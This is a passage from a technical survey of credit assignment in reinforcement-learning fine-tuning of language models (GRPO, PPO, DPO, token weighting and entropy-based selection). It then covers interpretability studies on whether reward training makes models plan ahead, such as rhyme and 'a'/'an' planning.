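Open-Reasoner-Zero used a much simpler recipe, PPO with γ = λ = 1 and no KL penalty, on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. It scored 48.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0 percent for a model that DeepSeek had trained with GRPO, and took about a tenth as many training steps. This result makes it hard to argue that PPO with λ = 1 is unsuited to long reasoning in general, though the SPPO results might suggest that it is.

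### Training on step scores

Setlur and colleagues added progress scores to an outcome reward and reported that training needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards alone, with final accuracy more than 6 percent higher. Part of this gain may come from a change to the update, in addition to finer credit. They scored progress with a separate prover and counted only the current step, which, as the previous section showed, keeps the prover's influence from cancelling and so gives the policy new information.

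PRIME (2025) uses the log-ratios of an implicit reward model as token rewards and keeps training that model on the policy's latest responses. The only labels this requires are for final answers. PRIME reports 2.5 times faster training and a 6.9 percent higher final reward than RLOO with outcome rewards alone.

The log-ratios add up in a way that makes PRIME's rewards less fine-grained than they look. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the undiscounted token rewards from position t to the end sum to

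r̂(whole response) − r̂(prefix before token t)

The second term is only a baseline, so on average the token rewards act like one extra reward for the whole response, computed by a learned model. They can reduce noise, and they can change the objective if r̂ differs from the grader's score, but they do not change how credit is divided on average.

Cheng and colleagues explicitly changed the objective by taking the minimum of the step scores. They report that PRM-based training reached an accuracy comparable to training on checked answers in about 30 percent as many training steps. But it eventually collapsed into empty answers unless they also rewarded correct final answers. Fast early progress is therefore a poor guide to the eventual result of training with a learned step reward.

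DeepSeek gave similar reasons for not using PRMs in R1, its 2025 reasoning model. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory, and human labels did not scale. They also wrote that a model-based PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. None of these objections applies to VinePPO, which estimates the credit for each step using only the final grader.

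### Reweighting the tokens of a broadcast advantage

Several methods from 2026 keep GRPO's single advantage but multiply it by a different factor for each token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes OAR, which bases the factor on each token's estimated influence on the outcome, and GRAIL, which bases it on gradient size. Computing these factors takes much less compute than sampling completions, but the factors can disrupt the cancellation that makes it work to give every token the same advantage.

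Suppose the model in the miniature example can write one of two filler words after A. They are equally likely and have no effect on the outcome. The expected reward after A is 0.8 and the baseline is 0.5, so both words have an average weight of +0.3. These weights cancel in the gradient, as they should. Now let the method double the weight of the first word. With respect to that word's probability, the average gradient becomes

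0.5 × 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = +0.3

and training makes the word more likely for no good reason. After B, where the average weight is −0.3, the same factor would make it less likely. A baseline of V(sₜ) in place of V(start) would prevent this error, because both average weights would then be zero before the doubling.

There is also no error if the factor depends only on the prefix, because both words then get the same factor. One such factor is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how undecided the model is. CARL (2025) uses entropy to choose which actions of a question-answering agent to train on. According to the survey, CARL needed 72 percent fewer gradient updates to match the results of training on all actions, but high entropy does not mean that an action contributed to the outcome. For example, a model may be undecided between two wordings that lead to the same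 answer.

### What the published comparisons control for

The survey also checked how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments. Forty compared methods using matching numbers of responses or episodes, and 39 tested what happened without the new credit method. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget, while 21 matched them in part and the question did not apply to the other two. Only 21 gave a figure for their method's overhead.

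The 42 papers are weakest in how they measure uncertainty. Ten repeated the training runs, and seven repeated only the evaluation, as *VinePPO* did. Half of the 42 reported no measure of uncertainty. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training. The papers are not a random sample, so these counts don't describe the whole field, but gains of one or two points from single runs deserve little confidence.

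The survey found no paper that systematically compares methods at equal total compute, with each method using that compute in the best way. A trainer can use the same compute to generate many responses with crude credit, as SPPO and GRPO do, or fewer responses with many completions from each, as VinePPO does. The survey conjectures that more responses may be better for short problems, and finer credit for long tasks with many turns.

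There is some reason to expect this, because the more decisions a single score covers, the smaller the typical effect of each one and the more samples it takes to detect that effect. The survey cites RAGEN, a 2025 study in which agents trained with one advantage per episode ended up repeating the same actions. But continuation estimates also take more compute as tasks get longer, since there are more places to branch from and each completion takes longer. For an agent, the trainer must also restore the environment at every branch, which can take seconds or minutes.

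## Measurements: which tokens change during training

Under GRPO, every token in a correct response has a positive weight, which favors making it more probable. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probability of every token in a batch just before and just after a GRPO step. Nearly half of the tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to the one their weight favored. The share of tokens that became more probable was very similar in correct and wrong responses, and the changes were of similar size.

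The pattern appeared in three Qwen models, with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. The count includes any change in log-probability above one millionth, so many of these movements may be tiny. Training only on the correct responses removed most of the opposite movement, so it comes mainly from the interaction between correct and wrong responses.

Correct credit requires some tokens to move in the opposite direction to their weights. In the miniature example, A is a good token even in the wrong response "A d", and B is a bad one even in the correct response "B c". These two cases make up 10 percent of all the tokens the model writes. A token's weight doesn't identify these cases, so something else must reverse its effect.

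### How one token's update reaches another

All tokens share the same network weights, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. Let gⱼ be the gradient of token j's log-probability and wₖ the token weight of token k. One step of size η on a batch of N tokens changes the network's weights by (η/N) · Σ wₖgₖ. To first order, the change in token j's log-probability is the inner product of gⱼ with this step:

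Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) · [wⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ wₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩] (sum over all k ≠ j)

The first term always has the sign of the token's own weight. The sum is the coupling with other tokens, and it reverses the direction if it is large enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) had already split GRPO's update into influences between tokens in a similar way.

To find out which tokens influence each other, Cheng and colleagues looked only at the output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state h into logits. In that layer, the inner product has two factors:

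⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ = ⟨hⱼ, hₖ⟩ · ⟨eⱼ, eₖ⟩

Here e is an error vector, the one-hot vector for the token the model wrote minus the predicted probabilities. For two occurrences of the same token, the second factor is roughly (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), where pⱼ and pₖ are the probabilities the model gave the token each time. The factor is 0.0001 if both probabilities are 0.99, and 0.49 if both are 0.3. For two different tokens, it is usually close to zero. Strong coupling also requires similar hidden states, which occurrences of the same token tend to have. It therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens that the model chose with low confidence.

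Different tokens can still be strongly coupled when they follow the same prefix. At the start of the miniature, A and B each have a probability of 0.5, so their error vectors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The inner product is +0.5 between two A's and −0.5 between A and B. Take the group A c, A c, A d and B d, with weights of +0.5 for the correct responses and −0.5 for the wrong ones, and a hidden state of length 1. The change in log-probability for the A in "A d", leaving out η/N, is then:

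- −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 from its own weight
- 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.5 from the other two A's
- −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25 from B

The total is +0.5, so A becomes more probable despite its negative weight. All three A's follow the same prefix, so they share one probability and must rise or fall together. Coupling extends this effect, which is exact for identical prefixes, to prefixes that are only similar. GRPO relies on this kind of generalization to learn small effects.

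*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives a side effect of coupling at a single prefix. When an update penalizes the token the model wrote, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model writes the third in a wrong response. The logit of the first then rises twice as much as that of the second, so the gap between them widens even if the first token is no better.

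Cheng and colleagues tested the coupling by leaving selected tokens out of the loss and measuring how this changed the probability of another token, the candidate. When they left out random tokens, the normal update gave the candidate a higher probability than the reduced update in 50 percent of cases, as expected by chance. This rose to 75 percent when they left out tokens that were both low-confidence and occurrences of the candidate's own token. Leaving out tokens that met only one of these two conditions gave 66 percent in one case and 43 percent in the other.

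These figures come from updates to the whole network, so the pattern holds beyond the output layer. But the test used plain gradient descent with a large step size, so it doesn't show how strong the coupling is in a normal run. Ordinary training uses the Adam optimizer, whose first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients and would have hidden how much each token contributed. The output layer is only a rough guide to how single tokens change. Updating that layer alone moved a token in the same direction as a full update about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

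### What survives the cancellation

Some pushes on the network, such as one towards a stock phrase, are equally common in correct and wrong responses. Let mᵢ measure how strongly response i pushes in a given direction. The weights in a group sum to zero, so the total push is

Σ wᵢmᵢ = Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − mean(m))

This is proportional to the covariance between the weights and the push. A push cancels if it is equally strong in every response and survives if it is stronger in the better ones. Cheng and colleagues call this the cancellation hypothesis and describe the result as hidden credit assignment to tokens. The same averaging makes broadcast advantages correct in expectation, but here it happens within a single batch.

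Cheng and colleagues tested the objection that GRPO reinforces filler as strongly as the step that solved the problem. They updated the same model on the same batch in two ways, once with all the responses and once with only the correct ones. Formatting and template tokens dominated the gains in log-probability when only correct responses were used, but the gains shifted towards content words and conjunctions when wrong ones were included. Wrong responses therefore cancel much of the reinforcement of filler, although a word's part of speech is a crude guide to whether it helped solve the problem.

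For a stronger test using continuation estimates, the researchers sampled tokens that had become more or less probable, and generated 256 completions from just before each token and 256 from just after it. The success rate after the token minus the rate before it estimates the token's advantage, Q − V. They divided this by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, to get the difference between the success rate with the token and the rate with its alternatives. For A in the miniature, this gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the difference between success rates of 0.8 and 0.2. On average, this adjusted advantage was higher for tokens that had become more probable than for those that had become less probable, in both correct and wrong responses.

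The gap is small enough that the paper plots it in thousandths. If the model succeeds half the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of 256 completions has a standard error of about 0.04, and dividing by 1 − p increases that error, so such a gap can only be detected by averaging over many tokens. Updates are thus slightly biased towards useful tokens. This is a much weaker effect than locating the decisive token in a response, though it can add up over many updates.

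The gap grew with larger batches or more responses per question. It shrank, and sometimes reversed, when almost all responses were correct or almost all were wrong. Both results fit the hypothesis, because cancellation needs both correct and wrong responses.

### Keeping opposite signals in the same update

Training software often splits a large batch at random into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. Responses to the same question can end up in different mini-batches, so their weights no longer sum to zero within each update. Later updates can't fully restore the cancellation because the model has already changed.

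Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps all responses to a question in the same mini-batch. The other delays the update until the batch has enough correct and wrong responses. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Standard GRPO | Questions kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
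| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain is hard to interpret because the standard run for that model collapsed during training, so the comparison partly measures protection against collapse. The table also gives no measure of variation between training runs. A third experiment supports the explanation more directly, because performance dropped substantially when the researchers put correct and wrong responses into separate mini-batches.

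Besides changing the cancellation, balancing the rewards discards some responses, so each update requires more generated text. DAPO normally drops questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong, which might bring part of the same benefit, but Cheng and colleagues left that rule out to save computation. They tested the remedies only on mathematics with 0-or-1 rewards and only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

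### Few predictions change over a whole run

A complete training run leaves most of a model's predictions almost unchanged, even though coupling spreads each update widely. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning, at every position in the trained model's answers to the 2024 AIME. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

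The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98 percent for one trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions. After reinforcement learning, the average divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose again slightly at the end.

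Where training changed the predictions, it mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three over 80 percent of the time for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's most likely tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

To find out whether these few changes matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write the answer but took the next token from the other wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. They limited the number of such swaps and then let the first model finish. The table shows roughly how many tokens had to change on the 2024 AIME to give one model the other's accuracy:

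| Training method | Tokens inserted | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's, into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's, into trained model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's, into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's, into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

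Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain doesn't depend on one or two decisive tokens. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader but still made the solution go wrong. Meng and colleagues conclude that the better solutions were already accessible to the base model, which is true in the sense that it could complete them with considerable help. The trained model had to evaluate every prefix up to the last swap, and under DAPO it supplied 280 tokens.

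The swaps are good evidence that the trained model's choices are sensitive to outcomes, because the tokens that training made more likely do lead to more correct answers. But they aren't evidence of internal planning, since inserting A in the miniature would help the untrained model just as much if the trained model had only stored a bias towards A. Comparing token probabilities can show where training changed a model's choices, but not what computation produces the new ones.

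Meng and colleagues also tried to use the sparse changes to improve training. They scaled each token's weight according to how far the model's predictions had just moved at that position. Emphasizing the positions where predictions had moved most raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 42.5 to 45.1 percent over three runs, while emphasizing those where they had moved least raised it to 44.9 percent. They take this as support for the idea that a few targeted tokens drive the improvement, but the results are weak support for either rule because the two opposite rules gave nearly the same gain.

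### Training only on uncertain positions

If few positions matter, a trainer might be able to ignore the rest. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) selected positions by the entropy of the next-token distribution. In over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01. The top 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of a fair coin flip. High-entropy tokens were typically words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which can change the direction of an argument. Low-entropy tokens tended to complete a word or a formula.

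They then trained models with DAPO but kept the gradient only for the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME than with ordinary DAPO. A 14-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on each, and an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with all tokens. Training only on the other 80 percent gave much worse results. The tests are small, so even the largest gains amount to two or three problems.

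The coupling formula suggests why models learn so little from low-entropy tokens. When a model is almost certain of the next token and then writes it, the error vector is almost zero. For a choice between two tokens, the vector's average squared length is 0.5 at even odds and about 0.003 at an entropy of 0.01. Training on low-entropy tokens alone therefore gives a weak signal, however important they are to the solution. The weak signal doesn't explain why leaving these tokens out helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues think low-entropy tokens may hinder exploration, since the models' overall entropy stayed highest when training used about 20 percent of tokens.

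Mostly the same positions also stayed uncertain after training. On text written by the trained 14-billion-parameter model, the 20 percent of positions where the base model had the highest entropy overlapped by 87 percent with the 20 percent where the trained model had the highest entropy.

Later measurements support a focus on uncertain positions but not a strict cutoff. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that low-entropy tokens had nearly the same distribution in successful and failed responses, while failed responses had more tokens with very high entropy. Some of that difference could come from harder problems, which leave a model uncertain and also make it fail. Cheng and colleagues found the widest gap in value between boosted and suppressed tokens when they counted the top 40 percent of tokens by entropy, not a smaller share. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO sometimes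 overturned the base model's confident predictions, and a rule that skips every low-entropy position would prevent those corrections.

Strict selection can also make training unstable. According to *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026), high-entropy positions often contain tokens the model thought unlikely, and emphasizing those can add a lot of noise to the gradient. The paper proposes a measure that combines entropy with the probability of the sampled token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studies how widely attention spreads over the context, reports that training on a selected subset can make response lengths collapse. It favours keeping every token in the update and adjusting the tokens' weights. *GMTS* (2026) still selects tokens, but by the size of their gradient.

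*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that the number of updates per batch also affects which tokens dominate the gradient. At first, unlikely tokens have the largest effect because their error vectors are long. But their importance ratios also spread out fastest over repeated updates, so clipping removes more of them, and with enough updates per batch, tokens in a different probability range dominate. Two studies can therefore have different results about which tokens matter because they reuse their data a different number of times.

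### Early tokens in DPO

DPO also changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence between a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its reference model as the trained model answered 1,000 instructions. The divergence was high over the first tokens and much lower later in the response.

They also cut the responses in a preference dataset short before training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 21.5 percent before training, after adjustment for length:

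| Share of each response kept | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the signal separating good responses from bad ones is near the start. The results with shortened responses support this, at least for this dataset and test. The falling divergence is weaker evidence, because both models see the same prefix at each position. Once the trained model has chosen an opening, such as a refusal or a numbered list, the reference model would often continue similarly. An early token can therefore account for most of the difference between two responses by determining what follows.

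Cutting the responses removes the updates on the later tokens, but the training signal still reflects their quality, because the preference label comes from a judgment of the complete responses. The weights on the tokens in the first half therefore include credit or blame for text that the trainer has removed.

Similar overall scores can also hide losses on some tasks. Qi and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same preference dataset, again keeping only the first half of each response. Its overall accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 75.9 percent, but its accuracy fell from 80.7 to 73.2 percent on ordinary chat and rose from 70.4 to 77.7 percent on reasoning.

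The ranking of tokens by size of implicit reward also changes during training. *Se-DPO* tracked a DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,000 preference pairs. Of the tokens in the top 20 percent early in training, 56 percent were still there at the end, whereas chance would give 20 percent. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so the early ranking partly reflects which tokens move first. Over the second half of training, the rewards tended to vary more at positions where the reference model had higher entropy (rank correlation 0.86).

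*Se-DPO* uses the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's entropy to weight tokens during training. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 40.8 percent with plain DPO and 41.2 percent with token weights fixed early in training. With weights that kept adapting, it reached 50.6 percent. Its responses also became longer, but it still led plain DPO by 9 points after adjustment for length. On MT-Bench, which grades each answer from 1 to 10, its score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. A second version, trained on different preference labels, scored lowest in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

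## Tests of whether reward training makes models look ahead

Since about 2022, alignment researchers have debated online whether reward training makes a model represent later tokens when it chooses earlier ones.

One side argues that rewarding whole responses ends next-token myopia, because each update then depends on later tokens and a model that could anticipate them would score higher. One proponent imagined using rewards to train a model on a game in which people always make the same poor move. Once the model understood the game well enough, it would choose a better move because of what that move leads to.

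Others argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses predictions of the future that the model learned in pretraining. They say a language model already computes properties of the next token that amount to such predictions, and reward training teaches it to use them. A critic of the first view agreed that the reward-trained model would play the better move, but argued that a plain next-token predictor would too if its prompt included a statement that the player had won by making this move.

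Both sides therefore expect outcome-sensitive choice. The open question is whether reward training creates internal planning or reuses planning learned in pretraining. If it creates planning, trained models should contain planning representations that are missing from their base models, which have only gone through pretraining. If it reuses planning, base models should contain these representations too, and a shorter training horizon, such as MONA's, would leave the planning from pretraining in place.

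### The 2022 steering test

An early experiment tested for foresight using only the model's behaviour. Two researchers wrote prompts that offered the model two options, labelled A and B, and told it to choose each with equal probability. One option was harmless and the other was toxic or false. They then compared the model's probabilities for A and B as the next token.

They ran over 1,000 such prompts. Three of four models from OpenAI's InstructGPT series steered noticeably towards the letter of the harmless option, while the base GPT-3 models did not. When both options were harmless or both toxic, the InstructGPT models gave the letters nearly equal weight. The prompts combined only about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates, so they are not fully independent, and the researchers advised readers to imagine wider error bars.

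The letter A is harmless in itself, so avoiding it seemed to require anticipating the words that would follow. The researchers later withdrew this inference because the prompt already contains those words, so a model can learn to avoid a letter that stands next to an insult by looking back at the prompt.

Most of the models had not gone through reinforcement learning either, so the test can't show what PPO does. OpenAI clarified in late 2022 that it had trained at least three of the four by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Keeping only top-rated samples credits every token for the rating of the whole response, which makes this training slightly different from ordinary imitation. If the samples come from the current model, the first update on them has the same average direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a top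 rating and 0 otherwise.

The researchers planned a follow-up with two kinds of prompt. In one, the letter alone would be a reasonable answer. In the other, the prompt requires the model to state its chosen option in full, so choosing A commits it to writing the insult. Stronger steering in the second case would be better evidence that the model takes later tokens into account when it chooses, but it wouldn't show whether a representation of the insult caused the model to avoid the letter.

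A commenter doubted that any such behaviour could show whether a model is myopic. Suppose a prompt states that the assistant never says anything offensive. A good next-token predictor will then avoid openings that tend to lead to offensive text. Fine-tuning a second model to imitate the prompted one should produce the same behaviour without the prompt, and so should reinforcement learning that penalizes offensive conversations. The commenter saw no reason to call the behaviour myopic when it comes from prompting or imitation but non-myopic when it comes from reinforcement learning.

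The researchers replied that non-myopic computation is the more likely explanation when a model has learned from feedback on complete responses and steers without being told to. But the critic's argument is strong, because on-policy distillation showed that training signals with very different horizons can produce the same choice.

Part of the disagreement is over what "myopic" means. Another commenter noted that choosing between "a" and "an" requires guessing the next word, and tested this on GPT-3. When the prompt described an orange predator from India, the model preferred "a", as in "a tiger". When it described an orange great ape from Indonesia, the model split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and wrote "orangutan" after either one. The commenter attributed the split to people's uncertainty about which article is right, and acknowledged that the two prompts differed in other ways.

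The researchers accepted this as evidence that GPT-3 infers later words, but still called the model myopic because guessing "orangutan" improves the prediction of "an" itself. The model does not sacrifice accuracy on the present token to do better on later ones. The researchers were concerned with which token's loss the computation helps reduce. The commenter was asking what the model represents, which the planning studies below also examine, several of them using "a" and "an".

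### What pretraining already teaches

A fair test of reward training must account for how much preparation for later tokens comes from pretraining. Wu and colleagues compared pre-caching, in which the model computes features purely for later use, with the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones, so training doesn't have to encourage preparation.

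The first test uses a synthetic task that almost requires pre-caching. Each position holds a random number x and a switch. The model must output x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on. Computing sin(10x) as soon as x appears is useless at that position, but it means the model doesn't have to compute ten sines at once at a later position.

Two-layer transformers learned to do this. Their hidden state after the first layer contained sin(10x) in readable form, and their error, adjusted for how often the switch was on, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096. With myopic training, which blocks the gradients from later losses to earlier positions, the error was between 0.97 and 1.26, the upper figure being the error of a model that always outputs zero.

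The difference between normal and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. In another test, a model received its stored context from the normally trained model and had to make only the current prediction. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens apparently reduced the normal model's accuracy very little.

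Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues started these runs from normally pretrained models, so the results measure what a model loses when training stops maintaining its pre-cached features. This may differ from what a model would lack if it had never learned them.

Rofin and colleagues trace where such features come from by splitting the training gradient into three parts. For a feature at a given position, the direct part comes from predicting the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions that use the feature. The shared part is a side effect of using the same weights at every position.

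This method was applied to a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet the network represents them to some extent. For these squares, the 95 percent interval for the influence of the shared part ran from 2.9 to 9.9, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached part. The interval for the direct part included zero. Much of what looks like preparation may come from shared weights. But pre-caching was essential in a toy task that required two layers of attention to work together, and models with myopic training failed to learn that task.

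Pre-caching and sharing are not internal planning in the sense used here. A stored sine helps the model compute its answer at a later position, but it doesn't influence which tokens the model writes in between.

### Finding a plan inside a model

The best-known evidence of such influence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They broke the model's activations down into features, which are directions that each tend to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it called his hunger a powerful habit, so the change affected the middle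 of the line as well as its end.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this into a general test. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

1. The feature points towards that token. When they translate its direction into scores for the vocabulary, the later token is among the highest.
2. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token no longer appears.

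If a feature points towards the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token, the model is improvising. The researchers leave a case unclassified if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so the researchers begin with a set of features that recovers at least 60 percent of the model's prediction of the next token. They keep the features that point towards a later token and suppress related ones together. They then search backwards for the earliest position where suppression still works.

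They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on short Python problems. One problem required sorting pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. The model wrote a comma after the list's name to make room for a sorting rule containing that 1. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. In another problem, suppressing features for "2" made the model replace the correct formula for tetrahedral numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, with a faulty recursive function.

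The second example also suggests that a feature can meet the criteria without representing a plan. The earliest feature that qualified was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, 162 tokens before the formula's opening bracket. The network has done very little computation by its first layer, so the feature may reflect a loose association with the number 2 more than a decision to use the formula. Strongly suppressing a feature can also push a model onto a different path for reasons unrelated to a plan, and that path may happen to leave out the later token.

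Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot rhyme rather than planning it. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word.

### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

Many earlier studies looked for plans by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a later token from a hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain that a successful probe is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting that way takes no planning. They require a representation to cause the model both to produce the later token (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that token (backward planning).

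*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probing and causal tests can give very different results. It studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, as they completed rhyming couplets. Probes could predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. In all three families, the advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the next position was largest in the largest model. In ordinary text, however, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies alone did.

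They then replaced the hidden states at the line break with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word. If the model used the information stored there, its second line should rhyme with the new word. This happened in 67 percent of completions for Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7 percent for each of the other 13 models. In most models, replacing the hidden states at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme much more often, with success rates of 75 to 85 percent for the largest model in each family. Most models therefore get the rhyme from that word, even though the line break also contains information about it.

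In Gemma-3-27B, the line break takes over around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, which together reproduced about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the entire hidden state at the best layer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between this model and the others is too large for the small sample to explain.

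### Does the planned rhyme shape the line?

A model that looks back at the rhyme word may still be planning, because it can use that word throughout the line to choose words that lead up to the rhyme. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single position. This steered the model towards the first rhyme without changing the input text.

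Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the next line in every model, and often changed the rest of that line too. For example, Gemma2 9B originally ended its line with "sing". After steering towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had the models complete what remained. The models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing in the remaining text required a rhyme. When a line had been steered towards a new rhyme, the models restored that rhyme about as often. In question answering, steering towards an answer that begins with a consonant made all 23 models write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

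Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in couplets. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Steering switched the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time and also changed the words before the rhyme. But a model steered towards the new rhyme reached it equally often whether it was given the changed line or the original one, so the changed words hadn't made the rhyme easier to reach. They reconstructed a process in which the model starts the second line with little planning, detects near the end that the line is about to finish, and only then retrieves the sound it needs.

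The two studies tested somewhat different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight tendency in the remaining words could affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model during the test, both strong influences that could easily hide a slight tendency. The results are compatible if rhymes only weakly affect the words before them in most models. Different models and prompts may also explain part of the difference in results.

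The Qwen-3 models did plan over shorter distances. When the 14-billion-parameter model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records, its features for "accountant" are active before it writes "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many errors. Freezing the model's other features made the effect much weaker, so the noun features work partly by activating other features that determine the article. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some planning features but often failed to use "an" where needed.

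### Base models and their post-trained versions

Three of these four studies compare base models with versions that have gone through post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Ma and Rui make no such comparison. The table gives the results that bear on the dispute:

| Study | Test | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Code problems on which the post-trained model plans | 7 of 13 solved | 13 of 13 solved |
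| Nainani and colleagues | Code problems on which it improvises | 11 of 11 solved | 11 of 11 solved |
| Maar and colleagues | Measures of planning for a rhyme | Lower | Generally higher |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Works | Works |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Writing "an" before a noun that needs it | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Writing "is" before the number 1 | Unreliable | Reliable in the largest models |

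The code results come from the first 60 problems that the post-trained Gemma-2-2B solved. Nainani and colleagues could classify its behaviour on 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Its scores are perfect because they chose only problems it had solved, so the base model could only do as well or worse. All six of the base model's failures were on planning problems, which would happen about 1.3 percent of the time if the failures were spread at random over the 24 problems. But the planning problems may simply be harder, which would be enough to explain this pattern.

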